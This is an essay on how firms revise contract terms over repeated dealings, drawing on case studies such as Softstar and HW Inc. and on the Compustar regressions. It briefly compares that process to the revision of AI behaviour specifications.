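# How firms learn to contract by revising terms, and what that suggests about AI behaviour specifications

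## What it means for a firm to learn to contract

When two firms deal with each other over more than a single sale, they usually write down who will do what, by when and for how much. A firm learns to contract when it uses what went right or wrong under earlier contracts to improve the terms of later ones. Some firms do this by adding detail after a dispute or after several deals with the same partner, while others copy wording from deal to deal for years although their own drafters know it is flawed. Economists long paid little attention to this difference because they tended to treat each contract as the finished outcome of competition. *Complementarity and Evolution of Contractual Provisions* (Argyres, Bercovitz and Mayer, 2007) objects that this makes contract design look like a one-time task.

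A behaviour specification states how an AI developer wants its models to behave. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The writers cannot foresee every request a model will receive, so they revise an incomplete text, as firms do with contracts. As with firms, one can ask whether they plan ahead, make changes after problems arise, or mostly keep old wording.

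### Why contracts leave gaps

A contingency is an event that may happen during a contract, such as a key engineer resigning, a regulator changing a rule, or a competitor making the product obsolete before it ships. Oliver Williamson, an American economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, concluded in his prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that every complex contract is incomplete, meaning that it doesn't provide for every contingency. He attributed this to bounded rationality, the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon's name for behaviour that is "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". People try to plan but cannot think of everything.

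The other reason contracts have gaps is the effort needed to fill them. Even when someone thinks of a contingency, the parties still have to agree on how they would tell that it had happened, decide who must then do what, and put the answer into words that a court could enforce. Argyres and colleagues take from a 1993 paper by Crocker and Reynolds the idea that firms face a trade-off. Identifying and writing in each further contingency takes effort, and a looser contract leaves the parties freer to adapt. But a gap leaves room for honest misunderstanding and for opportunism, where one side interprets the gap to its own advantage. On this view, firms choose how complete to make a contract, and they may leave a gap because they judged it not worth filling.

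Many gaps also do little harm. Williamson worries only about those where a large disturbance hits two parties who depend heavily on each other. For the rest, he borrows from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who in 1931 described a contract as a framework that roughly indicates how the parties will deal with each other, with the court as a last resort when relations break down.

### One buyer, one developer, three contracts

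Suppose a regional freight company, Harrow, hires a software developer, Pell, to build a program that tracks the stock in its warehouses. Pell's lawyer starts with the contract that Pell signed with its previous customer and changes the names, the price and the dates. A stored draft or past contract used this way is called a template. The two sides never discuss much of what it contains, such as which state's law applies, how to send formal notices, and the cap on what Pell owes if the program fails. This standard wording, which passes from contract to contract with little or no negotiation, is called boilerplate. The two sides spend their time on the statement of work, which sets out the tasks, schedule and responsibilities for this project.

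The statement of work requires Harrow to supply sample stock records so that Pell can test the program, but it has no term covering late delivery. The records arrive six weeks late, Pell's programmers sit idle, and the companies quarrel over who should pay for the idle time. They settle the dispute, and a year later Harrow returns to Pell for a program to schedule its drivers. The year after that, it returns for a billing system. Two firms that make a series of separate contracts with each other are engaged in repeated dealing, and each new contract gives them a chance to change the terms.

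What will the second and third contracts look like? Economists and organisation theorists have given answers that differ a good deal.

### Foresight

Williamson's transaction cost economics explains how firms organise their dealings by what those dealings cost to arrange, monitor and adapt. It assumes that people have bounded rationality and so cannot foresee everything. It also assumes they have what Williamson calls "feasible foresight", meaning they can still look ahead, notice the main hazards and agree on protection before they commit themselves.

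How much protection the parties to a contract need depends mostly on asset specificity, which is how much value an investment would lose if its owner had to put it to another use or sell it to another customer. A buyer of standard printer paper can leave a bad supplier, so a simple contract is enough, but a buyer whose whole business runs on one developer's custom program can't leave. When dependence is strong, the parties add safeguards, and if those are not enough, one may buy the other. The safeguards mentioned in the lecture include rights to information and audits, private procedures for settling disputes, and "hostages", meaning something of value that a party loses if it breaks its word. The oldest example in the lecture comes from Mesopotamian tablets of around 1750 BC, on which the parties to treaties set out in advance the curses that would fall on them if they defaulted.

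Williamson analyses individual transactions, so applying his analysis to a series of contracts takes some inference. Late records are an obvious hazard in any project where the developer has to wait for the customer's records. On his account, Harrow and Pell would therefore have provided for them in the first contract or judged them too minor to include. Later contracts would differ from the first only as far as the projects differ. If the billing system runs on Pell's code and Harrow could not move it elsewhere, the third contract will contain more safeguards than the first because more is at stake, even if neither firm has learned anything.

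The theory is harder to test than it looks because, as Williamson observes, some specific assets appear only while a contract runs. Pell's staff come to know Harrow's business, and that knowledge is worth little to anyone else. Even if a dozen developers bid for the first project, Pell may be the only sensible choice by the third. So the theory is compatible with contracts that lengthen as a partnership goes on. But it rules out, or at least makes surprising, a change in terms after a quarrel that both sides could have foreseen, if the stakes have stayed the same.

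### Searching after something goes wrong

The rival account comes from Williamson's teachers. He did his doctorate between 1960 and 1963 at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, where Simon, Richard Cyert and James March were on the faculty, and he credits them in the lecture. In 1963 Cyert and March published *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, which starts from bounded rationality. According to *On the Evolutionary and Behavioral Theories of Organizations*, that premise is also at the heart of transaction cost economics. The two accounts disagree about how people use their limited foresight.

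In Cyert and March's account, a firm holds an aspiration level, a result it would regard as good enough, based on its own past results or those of comparable firms. While results stay above that level, the firm carries on as before. When they drop below it, people in the firm start looking for a remedy, which Cyert and March called problemistic search. They look close to the symptom and to what the firm is already doing, and they stop when they find something satisfactory.

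Two decades later, Nelson and Winter (1982) built on these ideas in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. In their theory, firms run on routines, and when they search for something better they draw on past experience as much as on new alternatives. The chapter *Skills* explains routines by comparing them to the skills of a practised person. A typist or tennis player goes through a sequence in which each step sets off the next, cannot fully explain how, and makes many choices without noticing them. Pell's lawyer opening last year's file is a reasonable example, though Nelson and Winter don't make the comparison with drafting. Nelson and Winter (2002), in *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, add that both selection and learning shape routines. If developers with careless contracts lose money and close, the average contract in the industry gets better even though no single developer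 has learned.

On the after-the-fact account, Harrow and Pell's contracts develop roughly as follows. The first contract has the gap. The second adds a clause saying that if Harrow delivers test records late, Pell's deadline moves by the same number of days. It doesn't cover late approval of screen designs by Harrow, which is the same hazard. The scheduling project then stalls over a late approval, and the third contract adds a clause about approvals. The terms end up as a record of past troubles in the order they occurred. After the first quarrel, a more far-sighted pair would have written a single clause for any delay on the customer's side.

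Far-sighted people also respond to news, so a clause added after a dispute is consistent with either theory. How far the revision reaches is better evidence. *Learning to Contract* (Mayer and Argyres, 2004) describes the learning across eleven successive contracts between two computer firms as incremental and local, which fits Cyert and March better. Such judgements still carry some hindsight, because a problem looks foreseeable once it has happened, and the text of the earlier contract does not show whether the parties overlooked the hazard or saw it and chose not to address it.

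Terms can also improve in ways that neither account covers. Argyres and colleagues suggest that drafting can itself prompt a search for better terms. People who describe a task in detail begin to notice what might prevent its completion, and people who list what might go wrong find places where a clearer description of the task would avoid the trouble. If so, Harrow and Pell could discover the approvals problem while writing the second contract, before it had done them any harm.

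### Terms that do not respond at all

Both theories assume that somebody rereads the terms, which may not happen with boilerplate. Suppose Pell's template limits Pell's liability to "the licence fee", a phrase from when it sold ready-made programs under licence. Pell now charges by the hour, so there is no licence fee and nobody could say what the cap is. The phrase still goes into all three Harrow contracts and into those of Pell's other customers. A term that stays in use after its reasons have gone, or after people know its flaws, is called a sticky term. Whatever keeps it in place, we should expect its wording to be the same before and after the event that exposed the flaw.

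A single contract can contain all of these patterns, with an audit right written in foresight, a clause about test records added after a problem, and a leftover liability cap. In *Contract design as a firm capability*, Argyres and Mayer (2007) give a reason to expect such mixtures. They argue that managers, engineers and lawyers each have the knowledge needed to write good terms for different provisions. Pell's engineers lived through the six idle weeks and will bring them up when they help write the next statement of work. They have no reason to think about the liability cap, and the lawyer may never hear about the test records. So it makes more sense to ask whether a particular kind of term responds to experience than whether a firm does.

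### Measuring detail

To test any of this on more than a handful of contracts, researchers need numbers, and most measure contractual detail, meaning how much a contract spells out. They count pages or clauses, check which clauses from a list are present, or ask informed readers to rate how specific the terms are. Page counts are quick and easy to repeat, but a page of boilerplate counts as much as a page of careful planning. Ratings come closer to what matters but depend on the rater's judgement.

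The measures that Argyres and colleagues used show the difficulties. They studied 386 contracts from 1986 to 1998 between a supplier of computer services, which they called Compustar, and its customers. Each contract covered one project, and a typical one ran to about five pages. The sample was roughly a quarter of Compustar's service contracts, chosen by the first letter of the customer's name. Two Compustar engineers rated each contract's description of the task from 1 for very little detail to 7 for very extensive technical detail. A highly detailed contract might specify one technical lead for the whole project and two programmers for about the first thirty days. The measure of contingency planning was cruder because the engineers had limited time. A contract scored 0 if it had no contingency planning, as was true of 41 per cent, and 1 if it had any.

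A yes-or-no score counts a contract that provides for one contingency the same as one that provides for twenty, so it can show when two partners begin to plan for trouble but not what they add later. The engineers also knew many of the projects at first hand. That presumably helped them understand the contracts, but their memories of how the work turned out could have influenced their ratings.

Two clauses from the Compustar contracts show another way that length misleads. The first, a general clause, requires a party that wants to change the scope, price or timing of the work to ask in writing, and nothing changes until both sides have approved it in writing. The second applies only when the firms discover during a conversion job that the program needs structural changes. The supplier's technical staff must then discuss alternatives with the customer, the two firms choose together, and they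 keep a list of what changed and why. The general clause covers far more events in about as many words. It would have given Harrow and Pell a procedure for their six weeks, though it would not have settled who pays. A contract with ten clauses of the second kind would look more detailed but might still leave out the event that occurs.

A longer contract is not necessarily a better one. It may be long because the project is complicated, which is why statistical studies try to hold the project's features constant, or because the customer, as Argyres and colleagues allow, insists on detail everywhere for bureaucratic reasons. Clauses may also be easier to add than to remove. Argyres and colleagues expect partners to delete a contingency clause only rarely, since a long time must pass before anyone can confidently call the event unlikely. If they are right, contracts would tend to grow whether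 or not each clause was still useful, and growth alone would be weak evidence of learning. Argyres and Mayer define the skill of contracting as knowing how much detail to include and of what kind, which would sometimes mean writing less.

Some sociologists and organisation theorists go further and expect contracts to become shorter as partners come to trust each other, because a promise between people who know each other can replace a clause. A shorter third contract between Harrow and Pell could then mean that they had learned a great deal about each other, or that a lawyer had left out a schedule by mistake.

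People also learn things that don't get into the text. *Skills* relays three psychologists' example of a short written description of how to land an aeroplane. A student could memorise it in a few minutes but would still be unlikely to land the plane. Similarly, Pell's project manager may by now phone Harrow's warehouse two weeks before the test records are due, every time, and none of the three contracts would show it.

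## Case studies of the same partners over several contracts

A researcher can find out why a clause entered a contract by following one pair of firms, reading their contracts in order and asking the people who wrote them. Few have done this, because firms keep their contracts confidential. For *Learning to Contract*, Mayer and Argyres obtained eleven successive contracts made between 1989 and 1997 by two firms in the personal computer industry, and repeatedly interviewed people on both sides. They call the firms Softstar, which wrote software, and HW Inc., which made hardware.

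Lawyers negotiated the general terms, and engineers wrote a statement of work for each project. The first statement of work was 11 pages long, and seven of those described the product's features. The other four covered everything else, including how the two firms would run the project together. The most informative changes in the later contracts were to the terms on running projects together.

### Requests for changes

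In the early projects, people asked for changes to the work orally, which left no record of what they had asked for or whether they had the authority to commit the firm to paying for it. The third statement of work therefore required change requests to be in writing.

The new rule also led to late notices, probably because an engineer can mention a change by phone as soon as he thinks of it but may put off a formal request until he is sure he needs it. In the meantime, the other firm goes on building the old design. The sixth statement of work added a clause requiring timely notice. The eighth set out a procedure for reporting problems, and the ninth added an engineering change process, a fixed series of steps that takes a proposed change from request to decision.

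All four provisions deal with the risk that the work will turn out to need something other than what the parties first wrote down. Manufacturers had used formal procedures for engineering changes long before 1989, so a far-sighted pair of firms could have put one in their first contract. Leaving it out may still have been sensible, because on a small project with a few engineers on each side, a full change process could easily be more trouble than the confusion it prevents. But Softstar and HW Inc. added one clause at a time, saw how each worked, and had a complete procedure only by the ninth contract, so they don't seem to have weighed the risk once and chosen a level of protection.

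### The schedule

The seventh statement of work left the project's schedule for the firms to agree on after signing. This arrangement failed, probably because once both firms had signed, neither had much to gain by accepting a date it would rather avoid. There are still reasons to leave a schedule open, since engineers may not know enough at signing to set realistic dates, and a schedule that everybody expects to break is of little use.

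The eighth statement of work put the schedule into the contract itself, and the tenth specified which features each release of the program had to contain. Specifying the features makes sense because a developer could otherwise meet a release date by delivering whatever was finished.

The firms made this mistake after six projects together. They had already learned from change requests that a loose arrangement for sorting things out during the project caused trouble, but they didn't notice the same weakness in a clause about dates. After the schedule clause failed, they fixed the schedule, and two contracts later they fixed its contents. If they had been drawing general lessons about contracts, we would expect their experience with change requests to have helped them here.

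### What the engineers changed and what stayed the same

The clauses about changes and schedules came from engineers. Lawyers did not directly negotiate the statements of work. Over the same years, the general structure of the part the lawyers negotiated did not change.

This fits Argyres and Mayer's argument that engineers and lawyers know about different provisions. But the lawyers may still have learned. General terms mostly matter when a relationship breaks down, and this one lasted at least eight years, so the lawyers' drafting may never have been tested. Without such a test, we can't tell from the contracts whether a clause is good.

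Softstar also had other customers, and Mayer and Argyres found that lessons from those dealings did not carry over to its contracts with HW Inc. If Softstar had learned contracting as a general skill, it would have used those lessons with HW Inc. too. The eleven contracts show something closer to two groups of engineers learning to work with each other and writing some of it down. Mayer and Argyres describe it in much the same way, and treat getting better at contracts with one partner as part of getting used to that partner.

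### Whether the projects simply grew

The later projects were bigger, but size alone does not explain why their contracts were longer. Mayer and Argyres compared each project's cost with the number of pages on administration in its statement of work. The two rose and fell together only from the seventh contract, whereas they would have done so from the start if size had always driven length.

The argument against project size as the explanation works for the first six contracts but not very well for the rest. The written-request rule and the timeliness clause date from the third and sixth contracts, when cost and the number of administrative pages were not moving together. The reporting procedure, the engineering change process, the schedule and the list of features for each release all come from the eighth contract or later, so project size could still explain those four provisions.

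The content of the clauses is some evidence against project size as the explanation for longer contracts. A bigger project would generally lead to more pages, but its size would not particularly explain why a schedule appears in the contract immediately after a promise to agree on one has failed. Size and learning can also work together, since a bigger project produces more change requests, which cause more trouble, and the firms then write a procedure. In that case, the engineering change process is both a response to experience and something a larger project needs.

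It is also possible that by the seventh contract the firms had learned how much administration a project of a given size requires, in which case the late correlation would itself be a result of learning. But the seventh to eleventh contracts are only five cases, and they would look the same if learning had stopped and the projects had kept changing in size. Mayer and Argyres claim only that changes in the assets at risk cannot "fully" explain the changes in the contracts, and the evidence supports that.

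The study has other weaknesses that further analysis of the eleven contracts could not fix. The reasons for each clause come largely from interviews, and people can usually think of an incident that explains a clause, whether or not they had it in mind when they wrote it. Mayer and Argyres also had no records of how well the projects performed. They can show that the firms responded to late notices with a clause about timeliness, but not that notices then came on time or that the projects went better. The study also covers only one pair of firms, which were satisfied enough with each other to sign eleven contracts. Partners who added the wrong clause and fell out would not have left a series of contracts to study.

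### Learning from lawyers and templates

The engineers at Softstar and HW Inc. learned from their own projects and apparently little else, but other case studies have found firms learning in other ways. Lumineau, Fréchet and Puthod (2011), in *An organizational learning perspective of the contracting process*, studied a single contract and watched the firms write it. One of the three attended every meeting between the parties for 17 months, from August 2005 until the project started in December 2006. They also had every draft and conducted 37 interviews, so there is much less reason to worry that participants misremembered what happened.

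Rosacom, the firm at the centre of the study, was a French visual communication company with 25 employees. It had acquired exclusive rights to a famous toy and wanted to make cartoons about it, but could not afford the cost of about €3 million. It approached Mediacorp, a publicly owned producer of television series with sales of about €120 million. (Both names are pseudonyms.) Rosacom's managers had never written a contract in this industry, so they asked Mediacorp to draft one. Five versions followed before the firms signed.

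Mediacorp's drafts gave it a commission of 35 per cent on sales. Rosacom's managers had paid little attention to this clause, but the lawyer and consultant they had hired told them that 30 per cent was standard in the industry, and Rosacom's side wrote that figure into the third version. In the fourth version, which came out of a meeting that the managers attended without their advisers, the figure was 35 per cent again. The signed contract set 30 per cent for one country and 35 per cent for all the others.

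The other term was where the early artistic work would take place. Rosacom's managers believed the two firms had agreed orally that it would be in Rosacom's region. Mediacorp's first two drafts did not mention the location. Rosacom added it to the third, and it disappeared from the fourth. Mediacorp's negotiator had said that he was extremely busy and couldn't be sure the draft was free of mistakes, so the first omission could have been an accident. After it happened again, Rosacom's managers began to suspect a motive, and to realise that the location mattered to them more than they had thought. The final version included it.

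Lumineau and colleagues call the first kind of learning vicarious, because the firm learns from other people's experience. They call the second inferential, because people reason from a draft to what the other side may want or do later. Both happened alongside ordinary trial and error. For instance, Rosacom found that its usual lawyer was not up to the job, and then paid more for a specialist in intellectual property.

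Rosacom differs most from Softstar in the role of its lawyers. They insisted on more detail, supplied industry templates and at one point told the managers that they were too casual about drafting. The managers suspected that lawyers emphasise the structure of contracts because that is their profession. But Rosacom could not have learned what commission other producers charge from its experience with Mediacorp, however long, because a firm that learns only from its own partner can't find out that both of them are doing something unusual.

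The third draft was the longest, at 6,211 words in 25 clauses. The signed version was shorter, at 5,932 words in 21 clauses, but its clauses averaged about 282 words, up from 248. It was therefore less detailed than the third draft by total length but more detailed by words per clause.

This case is limited because Lumineau and colleagues interviewed people at Rosacom but not at Mediacorp. The idea that Mediacorp was slipping in favourable terms is therefore Rosacom's interpretation, and the negotiator may really have been busy. The researchers also counted any knowledge that widened what the firm could do as learning, even if its behaviour didn't change, which is an easier standard to meet than a change in a text. Most importantly, there was no second contract, so although Rosacom improved its terms from draft to draft, we don't know whether it would have written a better first draft next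 time. The evidence on that is discouraging, since the managers had left most of the writing to the lawyers and at the end of the 17 months still could not write a contract themselves.

### Learning from the partner and from a trial

Outside advisers can miss things too. Stouthuysen, Van Den Abbeele and colleagues (2019), in *Management control design in long-term buyer-supplier relationships*, followed a large consumer goods company over six years as it learned to manage a supplier. The company outsourced more than 750 activities, from cleaning to building laboratories, to a global facilities firm. The study calls the two firms MultiGoods and FacilityNet. They had never worked together, and MultiGoods' senior managers had little experience with contracts of this kind, so MultiGoods hired a law firm.

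The lawyers helped write a contract with strong protections for MultiGoods. It set targets for seven performance indicators and required FacilityNet to cut total expenses by 3 per cent a year and to do extra work whenever MultiGoods asked. The contract set up a committee of senior managers from both firms, but it included almost nothing on how the local managers and engineers who did the work would communicate. When construction projects began, FacilityNet's local managers received conflicting instructions from their counterparts at MultiGoods, and projects ran late.

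MultiGoods' local managers dealt with this by trial and error, much as the engineers at Softstar and HW Inc. had done, and set up joint local committees. After floods hit several offices in the fourth year and neither side was sure who should act, regional managers proposed a manual with contingency plans and named contacts. When MultiGoods bought other companies and FacilityNet had to take on the new plants at once, local managers on both sides thought the targets were unreasonable. MultiGoods' local managers then persuaded their superiors to allow 90 days before the targets applied to a new plant.

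The division of labour resembles the one between engineers and lawyers in the earlier case. Senior managers worried about whether the supplier would take advantage of them, while local managers worried about who was supposed to do what. Stouthuysen and colleagues argue that, to learn, a firm needs both kinds of manager and a way for local managers to tell senior managers what they have found. Softstar and HW Inc. may not have needed such a channel, because the engineers who had the trouble also wrote the next statement of work.

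The most unusual episode began with an idea from the supplier, FacilityNet. By the fifth year, occupancy of MultiGoods' offices had fallen over two years from 87 to 78 per cent in Asia and from 76 to 70 per cent in the Americas. The contract set FacilityNet's budget by floor area, so its managers had no reason to fill the space better. FacilityNet's head of operations proposed basing the budget on the number of occupants as well. MultiGoods' head of procurement suggested trying this somewhere before changing the contract, and the firms chose Hong Kong, where office space was expensive and they trusted the regional manager.

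After four months, FacilityNet's staff were redesigning workspaces and setting up shared desks, and occupancy in the Hong Kong offices had risen by 7 per cent on average. The following year, the firms revised the contract to apply the new budget rule everywhere and to share the gains from joint innovations. They added the sharing scheme in response to a warning from the Hong Kong manager that engineers who had found a few ways to fill desks might think the job was done.

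This was an informal trial. The firms chose a favourable site, and Stouthuysen and colleagues don't report a comparison with similar offices that kept the old rule, so some of the rise may have come from the attention everyone was paying. But the firms deliberately changed the rule in one place and watched what people did before writing it into the contract, which didn't happen in the Softstar case. Softstar and HW Inc. might have noticed the late notices sooner if they had tried the written-request rule on one project before making it standard, but they ran one project at a time, so they had no separate project to try it on.

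### Side effects of added clauses

The written-request rule had led to late notices in the software business, and a new rule also caused problems at MultiGoods. The new local committees ended the conflicting instructions but put more people into each decision. Reviews took longer, and it was not always clear who had approved which version of a design. The local managers then added a revision history to documents so that nobody would approve an outdated one. The MultiGoods case is weak as independent evidence because Mayer and Argyres had described similarly longer reviews and a similar remedy, in similar words, fifteen years before, and Stouthuysen and colleagues knew that study well.

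Incentives caused other side effects at MultiGoods that have no counterpart in the Softstar case. The yearly 3 per cent cut led FacilityNet's managers to concentrate on short-term savings, and people at MultiGoods complained that the supplier never tried anything new. The clause about extra work on request looked like easy protection when MultiGoods wrote it, but once MultiGoods began buying other firms, FacilityNet complied with every request and let quality slip. Under both terms, FacilityNet did what the contract rewarded or required, and MultiGoods found that it had also wanted new ways of working and good quality.

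Softstar and HW Inc. made repairs by addition. They wrote a rule, then a clause to correct the rule's effects, then procedures around both. MultiGoods' local managers also made additions, mostly outside the contract, in manuals and operating procedures. But when the senior managers reopened the contract in the sixth year, they removed the old budget rule and replaced "performance upon request" with "bid upon request", so FacilityNet no longer had to accept every extra job. The likely reason for the difference is that a local manager who is unhappy with a clause can usually write a workaround, but only someone with the authority to renegotiate the contract can remove the clause.

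Adding a clause can also change how the partners regard each other. Researchers disagree about whether a detailed contract signals distrust or builds trust by preventing misunderstandings. Faems, Janssens and colleagues (2008), in *Toward an integrative perspective on alliance governance*, studied two successive alliances (joint projects between firms that remain separate) formed by the same partners. The contracts had a similar degree of formal detail, but the detail was narrow in one and broad in the other. Narrow detail led trust to decline among both managers and operating staff, while broad detail led it to grow. How rigidly people applied the contract changed along with the trust between them, and relations in the first alliance influenced the design of the second contract.

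If that is right, the amount of detail is the wrong thing to ask about. The result also complicates the Softstar case, where each new clause seems to answer a practical problem, because some of a new contract's wording may reflect how the partners felt about each other by the end of the last one. With only two alliances, however, other differences between them, such as the people or the difficulty of the work, could have contributed to the difference in trust.

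### The contract as a store of knowledge

Mayer and Argyres suggest that a contract can store knowledge about how to run a collaboration. Suppose a new engineer joins Softstar in time for the tenth contract and opens the ninth to see how such contracts are written. She finds the written-request rule, the timeliness clause and the change process, and copies them. She has never heard of the oral requests or late notices that led to these terms, but her project still benefits from what the firms learned. Without the written contract, the firms would lose those lessons once the people who remembered them left.

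She inherits the rule without the reason for it. She could not tell from a clause requiring timely notice that it was there to offset an earlier clause. If the firms later moved to a system in which requests reached the other side instantly, she would not know that the timeliness clause had lost its purpose. Such a clause could easily become a sticky term through the same process that made it useful. The same could happen to a rule in a behaviour specification if the writers record the rule but not the incident that prompted it.

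The Rosacom case suggests that the sequence of drafts can record more than the final text. The consultant compared the fourth version with the third and found that the 35 per cent commission had returned and the location was missing. Someone who read only the signed contract would learn that the artistic work was to take place in a certain region, but not that this sentence had disappeared from an earlier draft, which had taught Rosacom to watch its partner. Lumineau and colleagues describe the contract as a shared memory for the two firms over the 17 months, and most of that memory was in the differences between versions.

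Recorded lessons also help only the people who consult them. The engineers who wrote the contracts for HW Inc. evidently did not draw on what Softstar had learned with its other customers, though some of it was probably on file in the same company. Law firms do carry lessons from one client to the next, which is much of what their clients pay for, but the knowledge stays with the law firm. Stouthuysen and colleagues mention this as a general drawback of relying on outsiders, because a company that does so may never put into words what its own people know. MultiGoods' first contract, for example, contained the lawyers' knowledge of how suppliers misbehave but hardly any of what the company's own engineers could have contributed about building a laboratory.

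Much of what MultiGoods learned never entered the contract. The meeting schedule went into an online procedure, the flood plans into a manual, and the 90-day grace period into the dashboard that tracked the performance targets. A researcher with only the contracts would have found the first version and the sixth-year revision and concluded that the two firms learned very little in between.

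## Statistical studies of repeated dealings

Larger samples could show whether Softstar and HW Inc. were typical. Researchers studying computer services, technology alliances and offshore drilling have tested, in various forms, whether contracts between the same two firms become more detailed with each further deal. Repeated dealing has opposing effects on how detailed contracts are. Partners who have worked together can write a clause more easily because they know what to put in it, but they may need it less because they trust each other. Ryall and Sampson (2006), in *Do Prior Alliances Influence Alliance Contract Structure?*, conclude that theory does not determine which effect is larger.

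An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel. Harrow and Pell, the freight company and its software developer, rank possible clauses by usefulness. The first would save them £1,900 in expected trouble, and each later clause saves £100 less than the one before. Each costs £500 to negotiate, so they stop at the fifteenth, which saves exactly what it costs. Three projects later they trust each other, and every clause saves £400 less than it did. They also know each other's business, so a clause now costs only £100 to negotiate. The fifteenth clause now saves £100, so they stop there again. A researcher who counted clauses would report that repeated dealing had no effect, although it had two large ones. If trust had reduced the value of each clause by £200, they would have written seventeen, and if it had reduced it by £600, thirteen.

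*Contracts, Negotiation, and Learning* (2013), a study of termination provisions in partnerships, argues that researchers should look for learning in how long partners negotiate, because experienced partners may reach the same level of detail in less time.

Firms also choose whether to deal again, so the average length of their contracts can change even if no firm learns anything. For example, if 50 pairs of firms start with 20-clause contracts and another 50 with 10-clause contracts, the average is 15 clauses. The pairs with short contracts might quarrel more, so that only 20 of them sign a second contract, against 40 of the pairs with long ones. Even if every pair reuses its first contract word for word, the average second contract then has 16.7 clauses. The average could equally fall if firms that insist on long contracts are difficult to work with.

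### The Compustar regressions

Argyres and colleagues could deal with part of this problem because 242 of their 386 Compustar contracts followed an earlier contract with the same customer, so they could check whether the contents of one contract predicted the contents of the next. They also recorded how many weeks Compustar had worked with the customer's business unit before signing, which was about 31 on average and 234 at most.

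They then used regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while others stay the same. The factors held constant included the project's value, how much innovation it required, whether the customer's own staff had to deliver part of the work, how hard it was to judge the quality of the result, and the year.

Contingency planning became more common as a relationship went on. For a contract with the average chance of including it, 59 per cent, the estimate implies that one more year of working together would raise that chance to about 74 per cent. The result held in every version of the regression and is the study's best evidence against the idea that partners replace contracts with trust. Task descriptions did not become more or less detailed as a relationship lengthened.

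Contingency planning and detailed task descriptions also tended to appear together. A contract with contingency planning scored about 0.8 points higher for task detail, on the seven-point scale, than a similar contract without it. Comparing successive contracts is more interesting, because a customer that likes paperwork will want more of everything in the same contract. If the previous contract with a customer had contingency planning, the next one scored about 0.5 points higher for task detail, and more detailed task descriptions were likewise followed by more contingency planning. Argyres and colleagues take this as a sign that working on one kind of term teaches partners about the other.

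That evidence is rather thin. Both estimates are about 1.7 times their standard errors (a standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample). This is enough to pass the one-tailed test that Argyres and colleagues used, which looks only for an increase, but not the more common two-tailed test at the 5 per cent level. Part of the same-contract result also disappeared when they put the length of the relationship on a logarithmic scale. Some customers may also simply prefer detailed contracts, and that preference would presumably carry over from one contract to the next.

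Contingency planning could also have grown for reasons other than learning. Under Williamson's theory, partners who have got used to each other have more to protect, and could add safeguards for that reason alone. The regressions also lack a separate baseline for each customer, so some of the effect could come from customers who planned carefully from the first contract and stayed longest.

Across all customers, scores for task descriptions fell by 0.12 to 0.16 points a year, which nobody had predicted. The fall totalled 1.4 to 1.9 points over the period, when the average score was only 3.4. Argyres and colleagues suggest that Compustar may have earned a reputation for honest dealing, so that buyers demanded less detail, or that it learned which details were unnecessary. They also suggest that learning between two partners offset the effect of reputation, which would explain why longer relationships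 had no effect on task descriptions. The Harrow and Pell example describes the same cancelling, but Argyres and colleagues had no measure of trust to check this.

### Technical terms and legal terms

Measuring the parts of a contract separately can show differences that a total cannot. Vanneste and Puranam (2010), in *Repeated Interactions and Contractual Detail*, surveyed 788 small and medium-sized Dutch firms about their contracts for buying information technology. The learning effect of repeated dealing was stronger for technical detail than for legal detail, and stronger in firms with expertise in information technology than in firms without it.

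Counting technical and legal clauses separately helps distinguish learning from trust. Suppose that over several contracts learning adds four technical clauses and no legal ones, while trust removes two of each. The total does not change, but the contract gains two technical clauses and loses two legal ones. Trust gives partners no reason to add technical clauses, so the gain must come from something else, and learning is the natural candidate.

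However, the split does not show that firms learn more about technical terms. If instead learning adds two clauses of each kind and trust removes four legal ones, the contract again ends up with two more technical clauses and two fewer legal ones, although the partners learned equally about both. Trust could well work this way, since people who trust each other may drop a penalty but still have to say which database they want.

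The result on expertise is more helpful, because a firm with computer specialists would be expected to learn more from a software project than a firm without them, but there is no obvious reason why it should come to trust its suppliers faster. The comparison isn't perfect, because firms with specialists may buy more complicated systems, and their specialists may notice more technical detail when they answer a survey.

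The Compustar results seem to point the other way. Hallberg (2024), in *Learning barriers in contracting*, gives task descriptions as an example of technical terms and contingency planning as an example of legal ones. On that classification, the legal terms at Compustar grew with the relationship and the technical terms did not. But the classification is doubtful for Compustar. The clause on what to do if a program turned out to need structural changes is contingency planning, yet an engineer who had met the problem would be more likely to think of it than a lawyer. The two studies may not conflict if the relevant distinction is who has the experience to write a term, though nobody has sorted the Compustar clauses that way.

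### Past alliances and current ones

Ryall and Sampson separated the effects another way, by distinguishing alliances that partners had formed in the past from those they were running at the same time. American public companies must file important contracts with the securities regulator. From filings between 1991 and 2000, Ryall and Sampson collected more than 120 technology alliance contracts in telecommunications equipment and microelectronics and kept the 52 that involved joint development. They looked for six kinds of detail in each contract, such as a deadline for each stage, the number of employees each side would contribute, or the names of the people who would manage the work.

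When they read the contracts case by case, the ones between strangers looked more specific. In regressions that combined past and current alliances with the same partner, they also found that such alliances were associated with less detailed contracts. But when they separated the two, past alliances were associated with more detail and current ones with less. They interpret this to mean that firms learn from an alliance they have already formed, while a second alliance running alongside the first acts as a hostage. A partner that cheats in one can expect retaliation in the other, so neither alliance needs as many clauses.

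The distinction is good, but the sample is small. Only 14 of the 52 contracts were between firms that had collaborated before, and the estimates for both kinds of alliance depend on those 14.

The estimate for general experience rests on more alliances, since the average firm had formed 25 with various partners in the previous five years. Firms that had formed more alliances wrote more detailed contracts with their next partner. This differs from the Softstar case, where lessons from other customers did not carry over. Lessons may carry over more easily between alliance contracts, perhaps because one legal department handles them all. Or firms that form many alliances may just be large and have always had good lawyers.

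Ryall and Sampson's fuller account, *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms* (2009), adds in its abstract that contracts are more likely to include penalties when a firm deals frequently, whether with the same partner or with different ones. Penalties are harder for theories of trust to explain than other kinds of detail. Argyres and colleagues argue that partners can add a task description or a contingency plan without implying that they expect a breach of trust, because neither has the unpleasant connotations of a penalty clause. That argument cannot explain why frequent dealers would also write more penalties.

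### A supplier's record

A buyer may also respond to what it knows of a supplier's past behaviour. Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, studied how the US Air Force bought engines. They measured a contract's completeness by how it set the price, counting a price fixed at signing as more complete than one agreed later.

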